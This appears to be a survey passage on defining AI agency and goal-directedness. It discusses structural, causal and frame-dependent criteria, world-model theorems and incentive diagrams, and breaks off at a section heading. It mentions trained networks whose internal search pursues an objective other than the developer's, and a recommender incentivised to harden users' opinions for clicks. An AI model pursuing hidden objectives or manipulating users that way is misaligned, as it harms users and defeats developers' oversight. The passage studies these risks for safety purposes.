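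Supporters of active inference often define an agent by its boundary. The inside and the outside affect each other only through the boundary, and the agent acts to preserve it. One supporter excludes rocks because pressing on a rock's surface moves the whole rock, so it has no separate interior. When a critic pointed out that this argument doesn't exclude black holes, the supporter speculated that a black hole might be an agent whose actions are all internal. The supporter also conceded that a system that people build and maintain needn't preserve its own boundary, and would call it a powerful tool rather than an agent. An AI system that pursued a goal for months could then fail the criterion simply because other people kept it running.

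## Agents identified by their internal structure

A black hole counts as an optimising system because Flint's definition depends only on where the matter ends up. Other researchers define an agent by how it produces its behaviour. Suppose two carts drive in the corridor with the dock in cell 3. One has a map and calculates which moves are most likely to take it to the dock. The other looks up its cell in a table whose three entries are all "right". Both carts drive right from every cell, so nobody can tell them apart by watching, but a structural definition counts only the cart that plans as an agent.

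### Search with an internal objective

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The planning cart could meet this definition by considering all eight sequences of three moves. From cell 1, "right, right, right" reaches the dock with probability 0.97, "left, right, right" with 0.81 and "right, left, right" with 0.08. The cart then carries out the best sequence. An engineer could send this cart to cell 1 instead of the dock by changing only its scoring rule, but would have to rewrite the other cart's table.

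The definition deals with the triviality problem directly. An observer can invent a utility function that the faulty cart maximises, but the definition excludes the cart because it contains no such function and doesn't search for anything. The definition also excludes a ball rolling into a valley. It would exclude AlphaGo's policy network, which Orseau and colleagues count as an agent, if the network only reacts to the current position.

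Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with training. A learning algorithm searches for parameters that score well on the developer's objective, and it may find a network that itself runs a search with a different objective. They argued that some training conditions make such networks more likely.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, considers the definition promising but sees two problems with it. It is unclear what counts as explicit representation, since people have goals but it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also fails to separate planners from local optimisers such as gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their parameters in small steps. Flint's program for finding the square root of two would arguably meet the definition because it searches for a number with a low error, even though it does not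 model how its answer will affect the world.

### Ngo's six abilities

Ngo proposes a list of abilities that make a system goal-directed.

| Ability | What the system does | Example of a system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A sophisticated physics model that leaves out itself and its outputs |
| Planning | Considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering system that considers only ways of splitting a question into parts |
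| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | A system that follows fixed rules whatever the results |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are distant in space or time | A system that ignores the long-term effects of its actions |
| Coherence | Acts as a unit to carry out the plan it judges best | A group of AI systems whose members work against each other |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | A system that makes one plan and sticks to it |

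Each ability is a matter of degree, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of them, while a satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent because it reroutes drivers around traffic.

Ngo also distinguishes a system's goals from the objectives that people or evolution selected it to achieve. Evolution gave insects instincts that let them maintain complex societies, although they do not understand what those instincts are for. An AI system could likewise gain power by trading shares very well, without having power as a goal.

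The list seems better suited to comparing systems than to classifying them. Ngo doesn't claim that it is precise or complete, and gives no way to measure the six abilities or combine them to decide whether a system is an agent. The list does make clear that a system can be very intelligent without being much of an agent. Ngo expects that agency won't arise unless training selects for it.

### Whether behaviour is enough

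People usually ask about an AI system's goals because they want to know whether it will be safe and useful. Supporters of a purely behavioural definition argue that safety and usefulness depend only on what a system does. If goal-directedness also depended on internal structure, two systems that behaved identically, and so were equally safe, could differ in goal-directedness, which would make it a poor guide to safety.

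One critic replied that the argument gets cause and effect wrong. Whether a car stops in time depends only on how it moves, but a mechanic still inspects the brake pads because their condition affects how the car will move. Goal-directedness may likewise be an internal cause of behaviour. The critic added that AI safety needs a theory of goals that applies to humans, since it aims to build systems that do what humans want, and that it is much less clear that human wants are just patterns of behaviour.

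The supporter who had made the argument accepted the point about cause and effect. The remaining disagreement was about whether anyone can specify which behaviour matters without considering what happens inside the system. The supporter still thought this was possible, but had no conclusive argument for it.

Ngo argues for examining a system's internal structure because real systems are imperfect. A system may be trying to achieve a goal without taking the best actions for it, so its behaviour alone may not reveal the goal. The intentional stance works well for people and familiar machines because observers already know which goals are likely, but they don't know this for a neural network with a trillion parameters.

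The behavioural argument seems right about two systems that would behave identically in every possible situation, but nobody can observe a system in every situation. If someone moves the dock to cell 1 and corrects the map, the planning cart turns round, while the cart with the table keeps driving right. An engineer who had seen both carts only in the original corridor could have predicted this by looking inside them.

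### Lookup tables and the agent structure problem

The engineer could extend the table to cover the new position of the dock. In principle, a table with a row for every possible sequence of observations can reproduce any deterministic policy for a fixed number of steps, including that of a highly capable planner. But such tables quickly become impossible to build as the number of steps grows. With just two possible observations at each step, the table needs $2^{100}$ rows, about $10^{30}$, for step 100 alone.

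The researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Lookup tables are the standard obstacle to answering yes, since a giant table could behave like an agent without having an agent's architecture. Garrabrant doesn't regard such a table as a direct counterexample, because the only way to fill it in might be to use an agent. The longer version of the conjecture is therefore that when a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention.

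Garrabrant considered the *Sphex* wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, and was inclined to count evolution as the agent-like process behind it. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat, and is equally unhelpful to a developer who wants to know whether the trained network itself plans. The conjecture that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure could also become true by definition, for example if behaviour counted as agent-like only when nothing but an agent could produce it.

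*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) discusses a version of the claim that applies to the system itself, in which a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very probably has an internal world model and a search process. A reader suggested a pathogen as a possible counterexample, since it can steer a whole population towards coughing without planning anything. The reader noted that one could still defend the claim by saying that a planner must have built the pathogen, though the claim would then depend on causal history again.

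*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) describes what a theorem relating a policy's performance to its internal structure might look like. The working hypothesis is that an agent has three parts: a world model that it updates as observations come in, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of its values that it uses to choose among those results. Altair imagines taking a class of policies and a class of environments, running every policy in every environment, discarding the policies that perform badly, and asking how much agent structure the remaining ones must have.

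Both classes need careful choice. If the environments were all mazes without loops, a policy of always following the left-hand wall would solve every one, and it clearly isn't an agent. To exclude lookup tables, Altair suggests limiting the length of a policy's description, or requiring it to keep performing well as the class of environments grows and the table runs out of rows. Let $S(\pi)$ be a policy's degree of agent structure, with 0 for a lookup table and 1 for an ideal agent. The hope is to find a function $f$ such that

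$$S(\pi) \ge f(\text{description length}, \text{running time}, \text{performance})$$

for every policy, with $f$ approaching 1 as policies run for longer and perform better with shorter descriptions. If such a function were known, a developer could put in the number of parameters in a network and its results, and get out a minimum amount of agent structure. So far the proposal isn't even a conjecture, as Altair says, because nobody has defined $S$ or most of the other terms. Altair would find a disproof just as exciting as a proof.

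Winter Cross, a research fellow at Dovetail, has proved a much weaker result in *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*. Cross assumes that every policy runs on a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. A lookup table policy is a finite list of inputs and actions, plus a default action for every other input. Cross adds up a policy's chances of success over all starting states and goals, and looks at how fast this total grows as the environment gets bigger.

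Eventually almost every new case is missing from the table, so the total can't grow faster than it would for a policy that always took the default action. A policy whose total grows faster than every constant policy's therefore isn't a lookup table. It must take at least two different actions, each on infinitely many inputs, and a finite machine can do this only by going round loops. Cross concludes that the policy's automaton contains at least two distinct loops associated with different actions.

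This is an inference from performance to structure, but the structure is very simple. A machine that takes one action when its input ends in 0 and another when the input ends in 1 already has such loops. Cross accepts that loops are a long way from agency.

### Causal models from adaptation

Researchers have proved more about the world model, the first of Altair's three parts. The good regulator theorem of 1970 was an early attempt to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But the theorem treats a deterministic policy itself as the model, even one that always takes the same action, so the three-entry table would count as a model too.

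*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it can adapt to a large set of distributional shifts. These shifts are interventions that change how variables in the environment behave. To count as adapting, the agent must adopt a policy with low regret after each shift, meaning one that does almost as well as the best possible policy. If the agent is optimal after every shift, the causal model is exact.

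*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the argument by working backwards from utility. To respond well when the direct causes of utility change, the agent must have learned how they affect utility. It must then have learned what affects those causes, and so on, until it has learned the causal structure of everything upstream of utility. In the example of the mouse on ice, an observer can infer what the mouse has learned about the floor from the slipperiness at which the mouse changes direction.

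Richens and Everitt's theorem links two ways of defining an agent. It implies that a system that meets Kenton and colleagues' criterion well enough for enough changes has also learned a causal model.

### World models from competence at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) replaces adaptation to new environments with competence at new goals in a single environment. The environment is a fully observable Markov decision process with no reward, finitely many states and at least two actions. Its rules don't change, and every state can be reached from every other.

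The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also specify actions. These goals can be sub-goals in a sequence, and the sequence's depth is the number of sub-goals in it. A composite goal allows the agent to complete any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

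The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal $\psi$ as an input along with the history. Richens and colleagues assume that it has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ for every composite goal up to depth $n$:

$$P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi'} P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi')$$

If the best possible policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8 and $\delta = 0.1$, the agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. Nothing is assumed about the agent's architecture or training, or about whether its preferences are rational.

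An observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities by making the agent choose between bets. Suppose the cart from the corridor can now pursue any goal it is given, and the observer wants to find the probability the cart assigns to reaching cell 2 when it drives right from cell 1. The observer gives it the goal of driving right from cell 1 ten times, returning to cell 1 after each attempt, and reaching cell 2 either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The cart must commit to one of these two conditions with its first action.

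| Threshold $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ successes | Chance of more than $r$ | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | more than 7 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | more than 8 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most 9 |

A cart that bets correctly changes its choice when $r$ goes from 8 to 9. An observer who knows nothing about the wheels can infer from this that the probability of moving is between about 0.84 and 0.93. With a hundred attempts, a change at 90 would narrow the range to about 0.894 to 0.904. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition rule.

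A less competent agent may switch at the wrong threshold, but it can't be wrong by much without exceeding its permitted failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a true probability of 0.9, this gives the following limits on the error.

| Success rate compared with the best policy | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
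|---|---|---|---|
| at least 90% ($\delta = 0.1$) | 0.14 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| at least 50% ($\delta = 0.5$) | 0.19 | 0.060 | 0.019 |
| at least 10% ($\delta = 0.9$) | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.042 |

Goal depth matters more than reliability here. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best policy must encode the environment accurately if it maintains that performance on very deep goals. The limit on error is much less informative for rare events, so a competent agent needn't know much about unlikely accidents. With $\delta = 0.1$ and a depth of 101, the error for a transition with probability 0.001 can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself.

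The result also fails for myopic agents, which are competent only at goals about the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract any information about the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal. Roughly, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

Competence at every goal is a demanding requirement, so Richens and colleagues tested agents that don't meet it. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's limit on the error useless. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

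*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version for average rather than worst-case performance, which also covers agents that choose at random. Suppose one bet succeeds with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25. An agent that places the wrong bet 15 percent of the time wins with probability 0.675 instead of 0.75, a relative regret of 10 percent. Low average regret therefore limits how often the agent can bet wrongly when the two probabilities are far apart. Nayebi stresses that the result only forces an agent to learn what its tasks test. For example, a cart needn't model the weather if its goals never depend on it.

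*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the full state, and shows that far fewer goals are enough. Strangely, the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the best policy for these goals can then act at random after its first action, because it has unlimited time, so only the first action has to be right. A penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

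### What a world model leaves open

These theorems don't solve the lookup-table problem. Richens and colleagues' procedure uses only the agent's policy, so it recovers the same model from a planner and from a lookup table that behaves identically. They prove that the policy contains the information needed to simulate the environment, but they say explicitly that this doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan.

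Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much information a policy contains when it is optimal for just one goal. With $n$ states and $m$ actions there are $m^n$ deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. If every possible transition rule is equally likely in advance, each of these policies is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which one is optimal therefore provides

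$$\log_2 m^n = n \log_2 m$$

bits of information about the environment. For a cart with three cells and two actions, this is 3 bits. The table that says "right" three times provides all 3, although nobody would call it a planner. The figure is also the same for every reward function that isn't constant, so it says nothing about which reward the cart maximises.

A world model doesn't generally reveal a system's goals either. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues derive a model from a policy and its goals, but the observer supplies those goals, so their theorem doesn't establish what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it one. A system could also have an excellent world model and no goals, like the physics model in Ngo's list.

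Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show how little the model depends on the goal. They study agents that learn Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ when pursuing goal $g$. Accurate Q-values satisfy

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward, $V$ is the expected future reward from the next state, and $\gamma$ gives less weight to later rewards. If an observer knows everything except $P$, each goal provides one equation for it. One goal often isn't enough. In a maze, for instance, Q-values for reaching the exit can't distinguish two squares that are equally far from it. Each further goal adds an equation, and with enough suitable goals only one model fits.

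In one experiment, Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to just four target positions and extracted the agent's model of the arm. They then trained new policies entirely inside that model. These policies were close to optimal at making the arm reach particular speeds, a goal the original agent never had.

In another experiment, two agents learned to control a simulated car in a valley, one trained on goals about position and the other on goals about speed. The models of the environment extracted from them were nearly identical. A developer who intends to train a system to be competent at many long tasks can expect it to encode an accurate model of its environment, whatever its architecture. But the same model could serve very different goals, so the developer couldn't determine the system's goals even from a perfect copy of its model.

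## Whether agency belongs to the system or to the description

An observer has to decide where the cart ends, which states to distinguish and which of its outputs are actions before they can extract its model of the corridor. All the criteria so far require choices like these. A frame is the set of such choices, covering the system's boundary, the variables and the candidate goals, that an observer makes before asking about agency. Some researchers conclude that no criterion can classify a system until someone has chosen a frame, and that agency therefore belongs partly to the description.

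### Choosing the variables

The researchers who proposed the causal and predictive criteria accept much of this. Kenton and colleagues write that whether a variable is a decision or a utility depends on which other variables the model includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. Three people apply the causal procedure to this process, each including different variables.

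| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

So the thermometer can be a chance variable, a decision or a utility, and none of the three people has made a mistake. Someone who leaves out the blueprint, for example, is right that a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer, because in their model the thermometer's mechanism includes the design work.

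The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In a common form of reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model of this system, Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents, an actor whose goal is a high rating from the critic and a critic whose goal is accurate ratings. A coarser model contains only one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

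MacDermott and colleagues add that the procedure's result depends on which variables the observer labels as mechanisms. They describe the same mouse twice, once with these labels and once without. The causal structure is essentially the same in both descriptions, but the procedure finds an agent only in the labelled one.

MEG, the measure MacDermott and colleagues propose, doesn't use mechanism variables, but it gives every deterministic policy the maximum score if utility can depend on the policy's own actions. Suppose a language model always picks its most probable next word from a vocabulary of 50,000. Over 100 words, it scores $100 \ln 50{,}000 \approx 1{,}082$ nats for the goal of producing exactly that text, whether the text is a careful plan or gibberish. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very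 informative. An observer can also get a misleadingly low score by leaving out the variable the system is pursuing. They advise treating a MEG score as evidence relative to the chosen variables, so a low score doesn't prove that the system has no goal.

### Reading a machine as an agent

Martin Biehl, Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo and others make the observer's choice part of the definition of agency. In their research on "as-if" agency, they study what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether some systems are agents in a deeper sense.

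Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from a machine whose internal workings the observer already knows. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem like the cart's, except that the decision maker can't see the state and has to infer it from observations. An interpretation assigns a belief $\psi(m)$ to each internal state $m$ of the machine, where a belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the POMDP. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

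$$\psi(m') = \text{Bayes}\big(\psi(m), \omega(m), i\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$$

Here $\omega(m)$ is the machine's output, $i$ is the input it then receives, $m'$ is its next internal state, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the POMDP. In words, the machine's beliefs must change according to Bayes' rule, and it must always take the best action given those beliefs. Biehl and Virgo use "agent" to mean the machine together with such an interpretation.

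One of their machines stores a single number $m$ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if $m$ is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. If $m$ is 0.5 and the machine receives input 1, its updating rule gives

$$\frac{9}{5} - \frac{72}{5 \times 0.5 + 60} = 0.648$$

This looks like arbitrary arithmetic. But suppose an observer reads $m$ as the probability that the world is in hidden state 1 of a decision problem published in 1978. In that problem, starting from even odds, action 2 leaves the world in state 1 with probability 0.45. Input 1 then has a probability of 0.9 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2, so Bayes' rule gives

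$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.9}{0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.55 \times 0.4} = 0.648$$

The match holds for every $m$ and both inputs, and the outputs follow the known best policy for the problem, so the machine can be interpreted as solving it.

An interpretation of a machine can be consistent without being true of the machine's surroundings. The hidden states it refers to may not exist, and an observer can even interpret a machine with no outputs as believing that it influences the world. Consistency doesn't depend on the machine's history either, so a frozen policy can count as an agent on its own, whereas under Kenton and colleagues' definition it usually needs its training process to count as one.

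### Many readings of one system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only a system's outward behaviour. They couple the system to a teleo-environment, an imagined environment that includes a success signal the system can't observe. The teleo-environment represents what the system supposedly believes and wants. An observer may attribute these beliefs and goals to the system if its policy maximises the probability of succeeding at least once.

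They prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. One direction of the proof relies on the same move that causes the triviality problem. For the faulty cart that goes left and then right, the observer imagines an environment in which any other sequence makes success impossible. If a cart chooses its moves by tossing coins, its policy can't be the only optimal one, because always making one of those moves would do just as well. But the observer can still interpret that cart trivially, by imagining an environment in which its moves don't affect its success.

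Interpretations of a single system can differ in more interesting ways. McGregor and colleagues describe a task in which a system has a 0.9 probability of succeeding on its first move and entering room X. Otherwise it fails and enters room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. Action A succeeds in X, and action B succeeds in Y. A second success adds nothing, so the system should choose B, which raises its chance of succeeding at least once from 0.9 to 1.

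One observer could say that the system now believes it is in Y, as if it had updated its beliefs on the assumption that it hadn't yet succeeded. Another could say that it believes it is probably in X, but knows that further success there is impossible. Both would predict the same behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always describe an optimal policy using either way of updating beliefs, though the second may require changing the imagined environment so that success can occur only once.

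*Formalising the intentional stance 1* describes its result about deterministic policies as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour. Its companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, questions whether agents can be separated from non-agents, even in principle, in the way Orseau and colleagues attempt.

The theorem rules out "optimal for some goal" as a criterion. It is less damaging to Orseau and colleagues' approach, which penalises long goals and so discounts readings like the faulty cart's. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that such readings will rarely be useful, and that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to judge which readings are better, which is how Dennett's theory excluded the lectern.

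They suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, which compares a system only with others that have the same limitations. This can change whether random behaviour counts as goal-directed. Suppose a cart has no memory or sensors and must go left and then right. If it goes left with probability $p$ on each move, it succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so tossing a fair coin is uniquely optimal among carts with these limitations. MEG, however, would give this cart a score of zero for every goal.

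### Four properties that depend on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They use an account from philosophy and biology in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that each of these properties requires a separate choice by the observer.

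The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick that can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. An observer of a neural network might draw the agent's boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or only around the last few layers.

The choice of boundary can change a measure of goal-directedness from zero to its maximum. Suppose a cart with perfect wheels starts in the middle cell and makes one move, going right if a coin lands heads and left if it lands tails. If the coin is inside the boundary, the cart moves at random and MEG is zero for every goal. If the coin is outside, the cart observes it and responds reliably, so it gets the maximum score of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats for the goal of being on the right after heads and on the left after tails.

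The source of an action is also hard to determine. We could describe a wall hit by a wrecking ball as performing the action of falling, although the energy came from the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues point out that the result of Kenton and colleagues' method for identifying the source depends on which variables are in the model, as in the thermometer example.

An observer can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. The observer can exclude such goals by preferring simple ones or by applying the principle of maximum entropy, but either method adds an assumption.

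Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The cart with a three-entry table might count as adaptive if its entries differ, since it can then produce different outputs in different cells. But an observer interested in learning would say that it doesn't adapt, because its table never changes.

The argument shows that a verdict depends on choices. Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A car's speed depends on whether someone measures it relative to the road or to another car, but a police officer has good reason to use the road. A developer who worries about what a model will do with its tools likewise has reason to include the tools' effects among the variables. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles should guide the choice of a frame, but suggest predictive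 power as one candidate. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof.

### Missing cheese, a black hole and two mice

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. Several of their examples concern maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), and readers can check these against MacDermott and colleagues' proposition that a system scores zero for any utility it can't affect.

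The simplest example is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every policy is equally good at getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. The proposition gives every policy a MEG of zero, because the mouse cannot affect whether it gets cheese. This contradicts Rajcic and Søgaard, who infer from the indistinguishability that the definition counts any system as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

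According to a footnote in the MEG paper, zero is also the highest possible score here, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but only because they all score zero. The example does show a different weakness, which is that a mouse searching every corner for cheese that isn't there seems to want cheese, and MEG can't detect this unless the observer adds a variable such as which squares the mouse visits.

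In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the proposition may not apply, because the mouse's choices can lead through different states with the same utility. They are right about its wording, which requires no causal path from the decision to the utility, but the proof relies only on all policies having the same expected utility. If the target is whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, the score is zero however the observer draws the graph. If the target includes the route, a mouse that always goes left can score above zero, but for a different goal.

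The example with two mice poses a more serious problem. Both mice can smell the cheese, and each observes the other's decision while making its own. This puts a loop in the causal graph, which the standard method can't handle. An observer can treat the situation as a game, but has to assume that the mice are either cooperating or competing, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Even if the mice take turns, a mouse that sees the other walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

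The proposition doesn't remove this difficulty, since each mouse can affect what happens. An observer could hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the other's environment, but the other mouse's score then depends on its rival. Suppose a mouse always runs to the cheese, which is equally likely to be on either side. It scores 0.69 nats if its rival is slow. If the rival always gets there first, the mouse can't affect whether it gets the cheese, so it scores zero for the same behaviour. Holding the rival fixed also excludes cases like the homeowner's dog, where the point of a policy is to change what someone else does.

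Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If these goals all lead to the same moves, more data from the same grid won't distinguish them, and an observer would have to offer the mouse something else to eat.

They argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem either, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw parameters which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because the networks only sorted data points. Many arrangements of parameters can also compute the same function, so a task may be hard to read from a network's parameters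 even when it is obvious from its behaviour.

### What a before-training test would have to fix

A measure that depends on a frame can still be repeatable, since anyone who uses the same grid, variables and utility function will get the same MEG score for the same mouse. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends such measures because they make the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. It adds that a high score shows only that some utility function fits the behaviour, not that this function is the system's own. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to stated variables and time horizons, and compares systems only when these choices match. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the measures in suitable settings.

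A developer running a before-training test should therefore fix the frame before seeing any results. Here is one way to do this for the cart.

| What to fix | Example for the cart |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The frozen policy and its memory, without the motors or the learning algorithm |
| Variables | The cart's cell after each move |
| Candidate goals | Any function of the final cell, but not of the moves themselves |
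| Environment | Three cells, three moves, a start in cell 1, and wheels that work nine times in ten |
| Rival explanation | A coin toss at each step |
| Changes that test adaptation | Swapped motor wires, with ten runs in which to notice them |
| Threshold | The score above which the cart counts as an agent |

Some tests need only part of this list. For example, MEG doesn't require changes to the wires, and the causal criterion doesn't require a rival explanation. If other people or AI systems are present, the environment also has to include their policies.

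Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables so that it is clear how to measure and change each one. Each variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another by definition. For example, "the cart is in cell 3" and "the cart is in cell 1" shouldn't be separate variables, because they can't both be true.

A developer who fixes the candidate goals in advance can't invent a goal to fit the behaviour, as Dennett's observers did with the lectern. The list may still omit the right goal, so the developer should try several reasonable frames. If a design counts as producing an agent under all of them, the verdict's dependence on a frame matters little in practice. If the verdict changes between frames, the developer should report which choice changed it.

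MEG and the as-if definitions both start from a trained policy, which even a complete frame doesn't supply. The developer also has to specify a substitute for that policy and give some reason to expect the full system to resemble the substitute.

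## Reading incentives from a training design

The most developed method for use before training uses the best possible policy in place of the trained one. The developer draws the planned training set-up as a causal influence diagram and works out which variables a successful system would benefit from influencing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves a rule for finding these variables from the diagram's arrows alone.

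The method shows which ways of doing well at its objective a training set-up makes available to a system. It assumes that training will produce a system that does well, so it doesn't test whether that system will be an agent.

### The path criterion

Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want it to recommend posts that suit the user's interests, without changing the user's opinions to make clicks easier to get.

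The diagram has five variables: the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, the posts it chooses (the decision), the user's opinions after seeing the posts, and the clicks (the utility). The posts affect the clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions.

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if it can gain utility by using its decision to influence $X$. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision $D$ allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path

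$$D \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to U$$

from the decision to a utility $U$ through $X$. In the recommender's diagram, only the later opinions and the clicks themselves lie on such a path. The original opinions also affect clicks, but the system can't change them because they come before its decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), a forerunner of this work, gives the reason for excluding such variables. Incentives are supposed to predict behaviour, so a control incentive should apply only to what the system can actually influence.

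Formally, there is an incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{pa}_D] \ne \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \text{pa}_D]$$

Here $\text{pa}_D$ is the information available at the decision. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the system would get if $X$ took the value that $d$ would have given it, while everything else followed from the decision the system actually made. For example, suppose that a batch of political posts hardens a user's opinions and a batch of apolitical posts leaves them unchanged.

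| Posts | User's opinions | Share of posts clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | either | 40% |
| Political | original | 30% |
| Political | hardened | 60% |

The best policy is to show political posts, which get 60 percent. The system would get only 30 percent if it showed the same posts but the user's opinions were what they would have been after seeing apolitical posts. Because of this difference, the system has an incentive to influence the user's opinions.

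If no path leads from the decision to $X$, the decision can't change $X$. If no path leads from $X$ to the utility, changing $X$ doesn't affect the utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal whatever the numbers are, so there is no incentive. If there is a path, whether there is an incentive depends on the numbers. If hardened users clicked on 35 percent of political posts instead of 60, the system would do better with apolitical posts and would have no incentive to influence opinions, although the diagram would look the same. A developer therefore learns more from finding that a path is missing than from finding one. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the diagram can't show which of two incentives is stronger, and that someone has to know the causal relationships before drawing it. They think the second problem is often manageable because many of the relationships follow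 directly from the design.

An incentive is a property of the set-up. It shows what optimal behaviour would exploit, but the trained system may not aim to exploit it. Ward and colleagues contrast incentives with intentions, which concern why a system chose its policy. They prove that both require the same kind of path in the diagram. A diagram can therefore rule out an intention in a system that pursues the diagram's utility, but it can't establish one. A real recommender, for example, might never discover that political posts harden opinions, or might learn to pursue something other than clicks.

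### Rewarding predicted clicks

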